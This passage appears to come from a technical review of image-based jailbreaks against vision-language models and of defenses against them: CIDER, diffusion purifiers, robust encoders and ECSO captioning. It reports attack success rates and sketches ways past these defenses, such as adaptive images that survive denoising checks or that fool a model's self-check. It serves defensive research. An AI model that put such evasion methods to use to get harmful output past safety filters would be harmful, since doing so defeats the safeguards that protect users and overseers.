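Ren, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Seeing the Threat*, separated these cases in four open models. GPT-4o-mini classified each answer three times, and the majority label was used. The table shows the results for FigStep as percentages of answers.

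| Model | Reading printed text | Refused | Partly refused | Didn't follow the request | Complied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL 2.5 | Accurate | 52 | 24 | 2 | 22 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL | Accurate | 18 | 22 | 0 | 60 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Couldn't make out the words | 20 | 30 | 2 | 48 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | Declined to read | 10 | 2 | 84 | 4 |

Llama usually failed to engage with the request at all, so its 4% compliance rate, by far the lowest, may not mean it is safer. When the researchers asked it what was written in an image, it replied that it couldn't identify people. Some studies count every answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, and by that measure 88% of the attacks on Llama would have succeeded.

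Ren and colleagues suggest that models that read text well are more resistant to these attacks, but their own figures are mixed. The two models that read accurately complied 22% and 60% of the time, and LLaVA, which couldn't read out the words, still complied with almost half the requests. When the researchers matched LLaVA's image embeddings to the nearest words, they found relevant fragments such as "illegal" and "method". A model can apparently pick up enough of a request to act on it without being able to transcribe it. *Text2VLM* (2025) also found that models struggled with printed text, and that printed text still weakened their safety more than typed text did.

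A model can still appear safe because it fails to understand an attack. Broomfield and colleagues translated their requests into Welsh and Tamil, and the image versions succeeded 8.58% of the time, compared with 22.35% in English. The models properly understood only 2.83% of the translated images. Much of the 8.58% came from one case, GPT-4o with single images in Welsh, where the success rate was 86%. Azulay and colleagues likewise attribute many of their failed attacks to misunderstanding, and expect such attacks to become more effective as models get better at interpreting images.

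To isolate the effect of a model's ability to read text in images, Song and colleagues varied the sharpness of the text for each model, because comparisons between models would also reflect differences in safety training. They rendered 770 requests, all with role-play wording, as images at nine resolutions and tested ten models. Three language models judged the answers, and a person decided the 4.1% of cases where the three disagreed.

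At the lowest resolutions, the models could read almost nothing, and the attack success rate was close to zero. The rate peaked at intermediate resolutions, where most models could still transcribe the text well, and dropped again when the text was sharp. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered none of the requests when they were typed, but it answered 42.9% of them at the resolution where it was most vulnerable and could transcribe 92% of the characters. GPT-4.1's rate rose from 12.7% for typed text to 32.5% at its most vulnerable resolution.

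Song and colleagues suggest that deciphering the text leaves the model less capacity to judge whether it is safe. They trained simple classifiers to recognize harmful text from a model's internal activity, then applied them to images. The classifiers detected sharp harmful images in the early layers of the network but degraded ones only in deeper layers, which is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it. The researchers ruled out one alternative, that small images succeed because they give the model fewer tokens to work with. When they padded the small images to the size of the sharp ones, the success rate on Qwen3-VL was still 69.4%.

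Clear text was not safer in experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues, where attacks succeeded least often with the smallest text and success leveled off at larger sizes without a marked drop. However, *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) supports the idea that reading a request can trigger a refusal. When given a neutral typed question, ten models refused 61% to 100% of images containing harmful text, compared with 10% to 93% of harmful pictures without such text.

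Purification could lower the attack success rate by making images illegible, and slight blurring could even raise it. In experiments by Song and colleagues, blur raised the success rate on Doubao from 3.5% to 46.9%. Testers can check for illegibility by asking the defended model to read harmless text from cleaned images.

The same researchers restored most refusals by telling the model to transcribe the text, judge whether it was harmful, and only then answer. The attack success rate on Qwen3-VL fell from 67.4% to about 4%. There were no wrongful refusals on 300 harmless document tasks, although answers became about twice as long. The researchers present this as a remedy for text that is hard to read, and leave open whether it would help with images that require more abstract reasoning.

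## CIDER, a detector that looks for adversarial noise

CIDER is a detector that checks an image for adversarial noise before a vision-language model answers. *Cross-modality Information Check for Detecting Jailbreaking in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) introduced it to stop tuned images. Like a purifier, CIDER runs the image through a denoiser, but it uses the cleaned copy only for measurement. If cleaning changes the image in a suspicious way, CIDER refuses the request. Otherwise, the model receives the original image.

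The designers suspected that tuning an image to produce harmful answers also moves its embedding closer to the harmful request. They tested this with 40 requests from HarmBench, five images tuned by Qi and colleagues, and five ordinary photographs. The tuned images were almost always closer to a given request than the photographs were, but similarity varied so much between requests that no single cutoff separated the two groups well. The change in similarity during denoising was more useful, because the tuned images steadily lost similarity to the request while the photographs changed less.

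### How CIDER decides

CIDER works in four steps.

1. It uses the encoders of LLaVA-v1.5 to turn the typed request and the image into embeddings.
2. It computes their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.
3. It denoises the image for up to 350 steps with a diffusion model and measures the similarity again every 50 steps.
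4. It refuses if the similarity has fallen by more than a threshold, τ (tau), at any of these checks.

Written as an inequality, CIDER refuses if

cos(request, original image) − cos(request, denoised image) > τ

If τ is 0.03, CIDER refuses when an image's similarity falls from 0.20 to 0.15 but lets the image through when it falls only to 0.18. A higher τ would miss more tuned images, and a lower one would block more ordinary ones.

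To set τ, the designers paired clean photographs with harmful requests and measured how far the similarity fell for each pair. They tried thresholds that let through 80% to 100% of these pairs and chose the 95% threshold, which gave a good balance between catching tuned images and accepting clean ones.

CIDER is therefore designed to let through a harmful question typed beside an ordinary photograph and leave the model to refuse it. The 95% figure comes from only five photographs, all paired with harmful requests, so it is weak evidence of how often CIDER would block honest users.

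### Results on tuned images

The main test used 800 pairs of harmful requests and images tuned by Qi and colleagues. CIDER detected 79.69% of them. JailGuard, an earlier detector that alters the input and compares the model's answers, detected 32.25% to 94%, depending on the model. JailGuard also took about eight times as long as the model alone, while CIDER added about one second per request.

Xu and colleagues repeated the test with requests from RedTeam-2K and with ImgJP, another method of tuning images with gradients. CIDER detected 81.37% and 93.87% of these pairs, respectively. The table gives attack success rates in percent, first without CIDER and then with it.

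| Model | Qi's images, HarmBench | Qi's images, RedTeam-2K | ImgJP images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 60 → 0 | 29.9 → 1.9 | 61.0 → 3.5 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 57 → 9 | 43.8 → 15.6 | 52.5 → 4.0 |
| InstructBLIP | low → 2 | 24.1 → 4.4 | 4.0 → 1.5 |
| Qwen-VL | low → 1 | 10.6 → 2.4 | 6.5 → 0.0 |

CIDER missed about a fifth of the pairs in the first test, yet the attack success rate on LLaVA fell to 0%, so LLaVA must have answered all the missed pairs safely. MiniGPT-4 was less reliable. In the RedTeam-2K test, the percentages imply that CIDER missed 149 of 800 pairs, and that LLaVA gave harmful answers to about 15 of those and MiniGPT-4 to about 125. CIDER uses LLaVA's encoders to measure similarity, which may be why the images it misses are mostly harmless to LLaVA but not to MiniGPT-4. CIDER's detection rate doesn't depend on the model it protects, but the protection it provides does, although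 its designers present it as independent of the model.

These tests also don't include an adaptive attack. Qi's images and ImgJP were both designed to defeat models without CIDER. An attacker who knew about CIDER could look for an image that still produces harmful answers but whose similarity to the request hardly changes during denoising. The 79.69% figure doesn't show how hard such an image would be to find.

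### Why CIDER refuses instead of cleaning

CIDER already produces a cleaned image, so it could pass that image to the model instead of refusing the request. Its designers tested a version that replaced suspicious images with cleaned ones. This version hardly affected ordinary tasks, but it was a much weaker defense. Denoising made tuned images less similar to harmful requests, but the denoised images still produced a significant number of jailbreaks.

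The leftover noise may not have caused all of these jailbreaks. In tests by Weng and colleagues, even a blank image made many models less likely to refuse, so a model would probably still refuse less often than it does with text alone, even if all the noise were removed. Refusing outright avoids both problems because the model never processes the image.

However, models protected by CIDER scored about 30% lower on MM-Vet, a set of ordinary tasks involving images. Xu and colleagues suspect the scores fell because CIDER refuses outright any image it flags. If so, CIDER blocks far more than 5% of the images in ordinary use.

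The way CIDER's designers set τ could explain the difference. They used harmful requests unrelated to the photographs, whereas an honest user's question is usually about the picture. Denoising removes some detail, which could make a photograph less similar to a question about it, and CIDER would treat that drop as a sign of adversarial noise. The designers didn't test this explanation.

Performance fell most on recognition, knowledge and language generation, and barely changed on tasks that involved reading text in images. This suggests that CIDER seldom blocks pictures of text, which would help users who upload documents but make CIDER worse at stopping harmful requests printed in images.

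### Mixed results from other teams

Two other teams compared CIDER with their own detectors. Both report AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen safe input. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. A score below 0.5 means the detector tends to rate safe inputs as more suspicious than attacks.

*Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested CIDER on six attacks and three models. VAJM is the attack by Qi and colleagues.

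| Attack | Type | LLaVA | Qwen2.5-VL | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAJM | Tuned noise | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| UMK | Tuned noise | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| FC-Attack | Content (flowcharts) | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| JOOD | Content | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| HADES | Content | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| MML | Content | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.24 |

These results are nearly the opposite of what we would expect from CIDER's design. CIDER did best on flowcharts, which have no tuned noise, and did worse than chance on tuned noise in five of six cases. If Liang and colleagues implemented CIDER faithfully, the results for VAJM and UMK cast doubt on its original claim, because both attacks use gradients to tune pixels.

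Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of safe inputs. Xu and colleagues compared tuned images with clean ones, using harmful requests in both groups. Liang and colleagues count an input as safe only if both its text and its image are harmless. If harmless questions lose similarity to their images when the images lose detail, CIDER could separate the groups in the original test and still rank many safe inputs above attacks in the later one.

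*HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports better results for CIDER. On LLaVA, CIDER scored 0.713 on images from FigStep, the printed-text attack described earlier, and 0.850 on MM-SafetyBench, another set of harmful image requests. On two other models, it scored 0.65 to 0.70 and 0.76 to 0.82. These figures suggest that CIDER can detect some signal in content-based attacks.

There are reasons to be cautious about these scores, though. Jiang and colleagues also give CIDER scores of 0.652 and 0.786 on two sets of text-based requests, although CIDER needs an image to denoise. On LLaVA, CIDER, JailGuard and a third detector called MirrorCheck came within 0.02 of one another on all four test sets, which is surprisingly close for methods that work so differently. A detector can also score well without recognizing anything harmful if most attacks are pictures of text and most safe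 inputs are photographs, because it only has to tell the two types of picture apart.

### The 2026 rerun on encoded requests

In July 2026, another team tested its own version of CIDER as part of a larger study of guard models, and dealt with that last problem by using pictures of text for both groups. The attack images presented each of 100 harmful requests from HarmBench in six ways: in full with clear, faint or partly covered lettering, in a flowchart, as a key phrase alone, or in parts scattered across a grid. The harmless images contained requests that sound harmful but aren't.

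The team set τ so that CIDER blocked a chosen share of the harmless images, then counted how many attack images it blocked. The last column gives the share of harmful requests for which at least one of the six images succeeded against Qwen2.5-VL.

| Harmless images blocked | Attack images blocked | Requests with a successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| No CIDER | 0% | 55% |
| 1% | 0.3% | 55% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 55% |
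| 10% | 5.0% | 55% |
| 20% | 9.0% | 55% |

At the 5% setting, CIDER blocked harmless images five times as often as harmful ones. Its overall AUROC was 0.515, barely better than chance. Even when it blocked 9% of the attack images, the share of requests that succeeded didn't fall. The blocked images either would have failed anyway or carried requests that also succeeded in another form.

After denoising, similarity to the typed text rose by an average of 0.0039 for harmless images and 0.0044 for attack images. At the 5% setting, CIDER would block an image only if its similarity fell by more than 0.0375. The change in similarity varied less among attack images than among harmless ones, so CIDER would block fewer attack images.

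CIDER detects adversarial images by measuring how much denoising changes their similarity to the typed text. A denoiser removes some of the noise in a tuned image, but a good one preserves printed letters. A picture of a printed request therefore has nearly the same embedding before and after denoising, so its similarity to the text hardly changes. A denoiser that damaged the letters would also damage those in a harmless document.

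CIDER also has trouble with these attacks because it compares the image with the typed text, which is usually a harmless instruction. Detecting the harmful request would require reading the image, which CIDER doesn't do.

### How much the rerun proves

The rerun's figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers' version of CIDER compared embeddings in the wrong space and mishandled the encoder's spacing. They found and fixed both errors while checking their code, but didn't run the test again. They say they can't rule out that a faithful version would separate the images better, and they don't offer the result as evidence about the strength of the published method.

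Their version also used a different denoiser, DnCNN, because the original diffusion model wasn't available to them in the form Xu and colleagues had used. DnCNN is a neural network that cleans the image in one pass, so their version checked similarity once per image instead of every 50 steps. The rerun covered only images of encoded requests, so its low detection rate could come from the attacks, the faulty code or both. A test on images with tuned noise would have helped distinguish these causes, because a working version of CIDER should catch many of those images.

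Five of the study's eleven attacks used only text, which gives CIDER nothing to denoise, so the researchers called it inapplicable and left those attacks out of the detection rates above. They did include them when calculating the share of requests for which any of the eleven attacks succeeded. That share stayed at 89% with or without CIDER, but the 55% figure is a fairer measure of the defense.

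The argument about the letters doesn't depend on the faulty code. A correct implementation might produce a somewhat different AUROC, for instance because some image layouts survive denoising better than others, but a plain picture of text would still contain no tuned noise to find. CIDER is unlikely to be a good defense against printed requests, though only a corrected rerun could show how far it falls short.

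### Who overstated what

Xu and colleagues mostly describe CIDER accurately. They say that it targets attacks that optimize the image, list its effect on other jailbreaks as "uncertain", and call for separate defenses against attacks that don't use optimization. Readers of their limitations section have no reason to expect CIDER to protect against printed text. However, their title refers to detecting jailbreaking in general, and they base their claim that CIDER generalizes across attack methods on a second attack that also tunes pixels.

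The 2026 researchers are less consistent. When they describe the errors in their code, they decline to judge the published method. Elsewhere, they call CIDER "dominated, not merely weak" and use its result to illustrate their argument about how to test defenses. They add that the failure is not a defect of CIDER, because its designers built it for a different kind of attack, but the faulty scores still can't support such a firm verdict.

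The 79.69% figure is the share of one set of tuned images that one version of CIDER caught, before anyone tried to evade it. It does not measure how many image jailbreaks CIDER stops overall. An operator who installed CIDER would still need another defense against requests printed in images. CIDER's designers suggest that one option is software that reads the text in an image, but they note that it fails against tuned noise.

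## Diffusion purifiers and adversarially trained image encoders

The CIDER detector denoises an image only to measure how much it changes. A diffusion purifier passes the denoised image to the model, so the user still gets an answer. Adversarial training leaves the image unchanged and trains the vision encoder on attacked images so that tuned noise affects the encoder less. Both purification and adversarial training can work well against tuned noise, but neither is designed to stop a request that a person could read in the image.

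### How a diffusion purifier works

DiffPure, the 2022 purifier on which most later ones build, adds random noise to an image and then removes it in small steps with a diffusion model. The operator picks a timestep, which sets how much noise the purifier mixes in:

xₜ = √α · x′ + √(1 − α) · n

Here x′ is the uploaded image, n is random noise, and α falls from 1 toward 0 as the timestep grows. If the uploaded image is an original x plus the attacker's change δ, dividing by √α gives

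x + δ + √((1 − α)/α) · n

On a scale where black and white differ by 1, the noise added at α = 0.99 has a typical size of about 0.1, while a limit of ε = 16/255 lets the attacker change a color value by at most 0.063. The noise masks the attacker's pattern, and the diffusion model tends to remove both. A black letter on white paper survives because it differs from its background by 1, ten times the size of the noise. Real images are more complicated because both noise and letters form patterns across many pixels, but this difference in size makes purification possible.

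Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this for image classifiers in *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models*. If a classifier usually labels noisy copies of the clean picture correctly, adding enough noise to the attacked picture also restores its correct label. A larger δ requires more noise. A printed sentence is a very large δ, so noise strong enough to erase it would also erase most other details of similar size and contrast.

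### Too little noise or too much

*Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) measured how the timestep affects MiniGPT-4's responses to the tuned images of Qi and colleagues. The table shows the percentage of the model's text-prompt continuations that were toxic. With an ordinary photograph, the rate was 34.8%.

| Tuned image | No purifier | 50 steps | 100 steps | 150 steps |
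|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 16/255 | 53.6 | 45.0 | 37.6 | 37.7 |
| ε = 32/255 | 59.4 | 45.5 | 43.8 | 42.3 |
| ε = 64/255 | 67.2 | 44.5 | 42.1 | 44.1 |

Purification lowered the rate at every setting, but never to that of an ordinary photograph. This seems to be because, after 50 to 150 steps, the remaining difference from the original photograph looked much like random noise, which alone can make a model less safe. Adding random noise to a clean photograph raised MiniGPT-4's rate from 34.8% to 44.1%. Qi and colleagues got lower rates in their test of DiffPure at ε = 64/255, so the exact figures depend on the implementation.

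More steps eventually damage the image. At 500 steps the content had changed noticeably, and at 750 it had little in common with the original.

Fu and colleagues found a similar trade-off when LLaVA captioned purified images. They compared their purifier, DiffCAP, with purification at two fixed noise levels, using CIDEr, which scores how closely captions match human-written ones. The lower noise level trailed DiffCAP by 5.2 points against weak attacks (ε = 2/255) and by 18.2 points against stronger ones (ε = 8/255). The higher level trailed by 11 to 12 points at every attack strength because it removed useful detail even when the attack was weak.

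DiffCAP tries to avoid this problem by choosing the amount of noise for each image. It adds a little noise at a time and computes the image's embedding after each addition. When two consecutive embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.96, it stops and denoises the image. It needed about a third of DiffPure's diffusion steps and took 1.1 seconds per image instead of 2.3. But for attacks above ε = 4/255, Fu and colleagues also set a minimum amount of noise, and an operator wouldn't know an attack's strength when choosing that setting.

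### Why readable text survives

A purifier changes the whole image to make it more likely under the diffusion model, without identifying which parts are harmful. Photographs of signs, labels and documents are all likely images, so a printed request stays about as readable as any other text of the same size and contrast.

Purifying unattacked images can make it harder for a model to read text in them. DiffPure reduced LLaVA's accuracy on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs, from 37.1% to 20.9%, but on general questions about photographs only from 74.5% to 67.3%. DiffCAP did less damage, with 28.3% on text and 70.3% on general questions. The diffusion model in Wang and colleagues' system works at a fixed size of 256 by 256 pixels, so the purifier has to shrink larger images first, which may lose fine print.

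An attacker can use bigger letters, but honest users can't enlarge the text on a receipt they have already photographed, so this kind of damage may affect them more than it affects the attacker.

### What the designers tested

Wang and colleagues developed DiffPure-VLM to deal with the leftover noise. They fine-tuned the vision encoder on images with random noise added, along with 2,000 safety instructions and 4,467 ordinary ones, and placed DiffPure before the fine-tuned encoder. They tested it with 1,200 text prompts that tend to draw toxic continuations. The table gives the percentage of toxic answers from the fine-tuned models, before and after purification with 100 steps.

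| Model | Ordinary photograph | ε = 16/255 | ε = 32/255 | ε = 64/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2 | 29.9 | 72.5 → 28.2 | 70.6 → 33.4 | 57.3 → 35.7 |
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 43.6 | 62.6 → 42.8 | 62.5 → 44.1 | 57.5 → 40.5 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 16.0 | 47.4 → 15.8 | 53.7 → 15.2 | 60.2 → 10.6 |

Purification now brings the rate close to the rate with an ordinary photograph, and below it in several cases. Part of the improvement over DiffPure alone comes from the safety instructions, since fine-tuning cut MiniGPT-4's rate with an ordinary photograph from 34.8% to 16.0% without a purifier.

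The attacks may also have been weaker than possible. Every image allowed at ε = 16/255 is also allowed at ε = 64/255, so a thorough attack should do at least as well at the looser limit. Instead, results fell from 72.5% to 57.3% on InternVL2 and from 62.6% to 57.5% on LLaVA, so the attack must have missed better images within the looser limit.

*BlueSuffix* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) adds two text components to DiffPure. A language model first rewrites the typed prompt so that the target model can more easily recognize any hidden risk. A small model based on GPT-2 then adds a suffix. It learned to write these suffixes by trial and error, with a reward whenever the target model gave a safe answer. The table shows attack success rates on LLaVA in percent, as judged by GPT-4o.

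| Attack | What it changes | No defense | DiffPure alone | BlueSuffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues' | Image noise | 57.5 | 42.5 | 0 |
| ImgJP | Image noise | 75.0 | 45.0 | 0 |
| GCG | Tuned text | 60.0 | 59.0 | 0 |
| AutoDAN | Text found by search | 80.0 | 80.0 | 0 |
| BAP | Image noise and rewritten text | 61.0 | 32.5 | 4.7 |

The image purifier has no effect on text-only attacks, as expected, and stops fewer than half of the otherwise successful image attacks in the first two rows. The text components must therefore account for most of the protection. The BlueSuffix paper's own comparison on BAP supports this, since the rewriter and suffix together worked better than the rewriter and image purifier. BlueSuffix slightly reduced the share of answers to harmless prompts that GPT-4o judged satisfactory, from 81.6% to 78.0%.

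Noise also added little to attack success against BlueSuffix. On RedTeam-2K, BAP succeeded 7.05% of the time against the defended LLaVA, while the same requests with ordinary images and no jailbreak succeeded 8.0% of the time.

Fu and colleagues mainly tested DiffCAP for accuracy rather than refusals, using captioning, question answering and classification tasks on six datasets. They also ran one small jailbreak test on MiniGPT-4 with 40 harmful prompts. The model gave harmful answers to 16 prompts with a clean image, 24 with an image tuned at ε = 16/255, and 14 after purification. The drop from 24 to 14 is encouraging, but the four categories contain only 3 to 13 prompts each. The researchers say wider jailbreak benchmarking is outside the scope of their work.

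None of the three teams tested role-play pictures, visual riddles or requests printed in images. For BlueSuffix's MM-SafetyBench results, Zhao and colleagues used the benchmark's 1,680 questions as typed text with tuned images from BAP, rather than the pictures the benchmark is known for, which combine printed words with generated scenes.

BlueSuffix has a weakness because its rewriter and suffix generator both work from the typed text. If the attacker prints the harmful request in the picture and types a harmless instruction, both components receive only the harmless instruction, and the purifier leaves the printed words in place. The suffix might still make the model more cautious, since the generator's training rewarded safe answers to harmful prompts, but the published results don't show how much.

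DiffPure-VLM has a better chance against printed requests than its purifier alone, because half of its safety instructions come from VLGuard, a training set that includes images with harmful content. Any protection would probably come from fine-tuning on this data, so a useful test would compare the fine-tuned model with and without the purifier.

### Gradients through the purifier

An attacker can still compute gradients through a diffusion purifier, but doing so takes a lot of compute and memory. *DiffAttack* (2023) limits the memory needed by splitting the chain of denoising steps into segments and computing the gradient through one segment at a time.

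*Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026), a survey of diffusion-based attacks and defenses, reports that this attack lowered the accuracy of purified classifiers by 20% on small photographs at ε = 8/255 and by 10% on larger ones at ε = 4/255. The survey calls such defenses broken. The figures show that earlier tests overestimated their robustness, but not that purification is useless.

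Attackers can also make changes that a purifier is less likely to remove. Purifiers make images look more natural, so some attacks use a diffusion model to keep the altered image looking natural while they tune it. Alotaibi and Ahmed list one such attack that remained effective against classifiers protected by DiffPure. These attacks still depend on tuning, but they show that a purifier can fail even when the image contains no printed words.

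The three defenses for vision-language models have faced weaker tests. Wang and colleagues report no attack through DiffPure-VLM's purifier. Zhao and colleagues gave an attacker full knowledge of BlueSuffix, including its suffix generator, and reran BAP from the cleaned prompts. BAP's average success rate rose only from 4.65% to 5.64%. This test was adaptive, but the attacker worked from BlueSuffix's outputs and did not optimize the image through the denoising chain.

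Fu and colleagues came closer by using BPDA, the stand-in gradient method from the 2018 classifier work, and averaging over three random runs. DiffCAP held up well. At ε = 8/255, LLaVA's caption score on one dataset fell from 122.2 with clean images to 114.9.

A stronger attack would probably do more damage, because the stand-in gradient ignores what happens inside the denoising chain and each attack ran for only 50 iterations. Averaging over random runs should normally help an attacker, but it made the attack less effective in four of the eight comparisons. Three runs may be too few to average out the randomness, or 100 images per dataset may be too few to show a difference. All of these attacks were also designed to degrade captions or answers, so they don't test how well DiffCAP would resist an adaptive jailbreak.

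CoDefend, a 2025 defense, combines a diffusion-style image purifier with a protective text prefix. Its designers reported large gains in captioning and question answering, including against attacks it hadn't trained on. In their survey, Alotaibi and Ahmed identify the same gap here, having found no published attack that computes gradients through its purifier. They conclude that nobody has properly audited the defense.

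### Training the encoder on attacked images

Adversarial training, the approach behind the two classifier defenses that held up in 2018, has this goal:

minimize over weights θ: the average of max loss(θ, x + δ), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the noise that harms the model most, and the outer minimum is the training. The model takes the image without a cleaning step, so an attacker with the weights can still compute ordinary gradients. When a strong gradient attack fails, that is therefore better evidence of robustness for an adversarially trained model than for a purifier.

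Most versions of adversarial training retrain only the vision encoder and then put it back into an existing model. TeCoA does this using labeled images, while FARE trains the encoder to give an attacked image nearly the same embedding as the original. Sim-CLIP+ also pulls the two embeddings together, and its training was adapted specifically to resist jailbreaks that optimize an image.

Keeping the new embeddings close to the old ones lets developers reuse the rest of the model, but it limits how robust the encoder can become. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) removed this restriction by training LLaVA around encoders that had already been adversarially trained on huge collections of images and captions. Robust-LLaVA, an earlier model by the same lead author, also used such encoders.

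Under strong attacks, the new models scored on average 28 points higher on captioning and 11.7% higher in question-answering accuracy than models with swapped-in encoders. The choice of encoder mattered a great deal. Adversarial training made a LLaVA with an ordinary encoder worse on both clean and attacked images.

The improvement also carried over to jailbreaks that use tuned noise. Although the models had no training against jailbreaks and the attacker had their weights, they produced substantially less toxic text at every attack strength. This is good evidence that robustness learned on one task can protect against attacks on another. But in both cases the attacker changed pixels within a limit, so the result is weak evidence of how the models handle requests that a person could read.

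### Better safety or poorer reading

HADES, a 2024 attack, shows why carryover is hard to measure. It combines harmful words in the image, a generated scene that reinforces them, and tuned noise, but only the noise comes from gradients. Alotaibi and Ahmed report its success rate as 90.26% on LLaVA-1.5 and 71.60% on Gemini Pro Vision.

If a robust encoder lowers the success rate of HADES, it may have neutralized the noise, as it was trained to do. It may also have made the printed words harder to read, or changed the embeddings so that the language model recognizes the request and refuses. Only the last would make the model safer against printed requests. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by running HADES with and without the noise, and by checking whether the model can still read harmless text in the same layout.

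There is good reason to test how well these models read text in images. Fu and colleagues tested LLaVA with versions of TeCoA and FARE trained at ε = 4/255. The table shows percent accuracy on clean images and on images attacked at the same ε.

| Encoder | Text questions, clean | Text questions, attacked | General questions, clean | General questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.1 | 0.0 | 74.5 | 0.0 |
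| TeCoA | 20.7 | 9.3 | 63.2 | 31.7 |
| FARE | 27.6 | 10.9 | 68.3 | 30.5 |

With TeCoA, the model lost 44% of its accuracy on clean text questions but only 15% on general ones. With FARE, it lost 26% and 8%. Both encoders clearly resist noise, but they also make the model worse at reading text. A lower success rate for printed requests could therefore be due to poor reading, and the reduction might disappear if the attacker used larger letters.

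The test on attacked images gives purifiers an advantage over retrained encoders, because the attacker had the gradients of the model, which includes the encoder, but knew nothing about the purifier. Under these conditions, DiffPure scored far higher than either encoder, with 66.0% on general questions.

Making the encoder harder to mislead with words may not be enough either. In tests on SCAM, a 2025 set of photographs with misleading handwritten words added to the scene, a more typographically robust encoder did not make the full model more robust. Those words are meant to make a model misidentify an object, not to request something harmful. In a jailbreak, the language model still has to decide whether to refuse, and swapping the encoder doesn't train it to refuse anything new.

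## Replacing the image with a caption

A purifier or a robust encoder still gives the language model an image, including any request that a person could read in it. ECSO ("Eyes Closed, Safety On"), the captioning system of Gou and colleagues introduced earlier, can remove the image. It aims to restore the refusals that the model learned from text, without extra training.

### How ECSO works

The same model carries out all four steps. Here v is the image and x is the user's question.

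1. It answers as usual: a = answer(v, x).
2. It judges whether its own answer is harmful: check(v, x, a). If not, the user gets that answer and the process stops.
3. If the answer is harmful, the model writes a caption with the question in view: c = describe(v, x).
4. It answers again from the caption, under an instruction to be harmless and ethical: answer(c, x).

The last step doesn't use v, so the pixels can affect the final answer only through the caption, and gradients can't pass through the caption's words. But the first answer and the check both take v as an input, so an attacker with the weights can compute gradients through either. The attacker could try to tune one image so that it draws a harmful answer and also makes the model judge that answer harmless. If this worked, the process would stop before the caption step. Gou and colleagues report no attack of this kind, so their results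 don't show how hard it would be.

The details a caption keeps depend on the question it is written for. For a photograph of two elephants, a caption written with the question in view included where each elephant stood, and the model answered correctly. It answered incorrectly when given a general caption that left out the positions. In the paper's examples of printed requests, the captions quoted the harmful words, which ECSO needs for the language model to recognize and refuse the requests.

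Captions can also contain things that the image doesn't show. Qwen-VL-Chat captioned an empty numbered list from FigStep, the printed-text attack described earlier, as if someone had filled it in. MiniGPT-4 captioned a tuned image from Qi and colleagues with a hateful speech about humanity, so the image's noise still affected the text that replaced it. ECSO's final answer was a refusal in both cases, but each is a single example.

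### The original tests

Most of the original evidence for ECSO comes from images that convey the request. Gou and colleagues tested five open models on eight topics from MM-SafetyBench, including fraud and malware. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers without and with ECSO. GPT-4 judged the answers and a person checked its verdicts.

| Model | Typed request, no image | Printed words | Generated picture with printed words |
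|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 18.1 | 51.9 → 9.7 | 51.2 → 13.6 |
| ShareGPT4V | 19.7 | 52.4 → 10.6 | 52.2 → 14.7 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 18.6 | 50.1 → 16.7 | 56.1 → 19.4 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 7.9 | 41.6 → 12.7 | 47.5 → 16.6 |
| InternLM-XComposer | 13.8 | 48.1 → 25.6 | 46.0 → 21.5 |

(For LLaVA without ECSO, the paper prints averages that don't match its own results by topic. The figures here come from those results and agree with the improvements it states.)

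These are large reductions against attacks that a purifier would not remove. With ECSO, LLaVA and ShareGPT4V even answered image requests more safely than typed ones. Captioning alone can't explain that, because at best it turns an image request into a typed one. The researchers attribute the extra safety to the instruction to be harmless and ethical.

The same instruction may account for much of the protection on VLSafe, which pairs harmful questions with harmless pictures. LLaVA gave harmful answers to about 79.5% of the questions without ECSO and 8.2% with it. The rate was 14.4% when the researchers kept the picture beside the caption in the final step, so most of the improvement didn't depend on removing it. They call the picture's removal the key to safer answers, but that claim fits MM-SafetyBench better, where they report a larger loss of safety when the picture stayed.

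ECSO can restore a refusal only if the model already refuses the same request in text. The researchers left five MM-SafetyBench topics, including legal advice and political lobbying, out of their main results because the models usually failed on them even without an image. On those topics, ECSO lowered LLaVA's rate of unsafe answers to pictures with printed words from 97.8% to 97.5%.

The defense also depends on how well the model judges its own answers. On 1,000 answers written by LLaVA, half of them harmful, the five models judged 86.9% to 96.6% correctly. This was a fairly easy test, since the harmful answers all came from two sets of harmful requests and the safe ones from ordinary questions about pictures. On three sets of ordinary tasks, the false alarm rate was 0% to 4.6%, and scores hardly changed.

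Gou and colleagues also used ECSO to produce training data. They fine-tuned LLaVA on 232 of ECSO's safe answers, mixed with some ordinary ones. Without ECSO running, the fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to 18.6% of the pictures with printed words, down from 51.2% before fine-tuning. Adding ECSO lowered this to 9.9%.

### Weaker results on newer tests

Other teams have found less protection. *Visual-RolePlay* reported only a modest effect on its role-play images. *DefenSee* (2025), which presents a competing defense, found that ECSO wrongly refused fewer harmless requests than any other method it compared, at 3.9% on MiniGPT-4 and 3.2% on a version of LLaVA. But attacks still succeeded 43.0% of the time on MiniGPT-4 and 35.1% on LLaVA.

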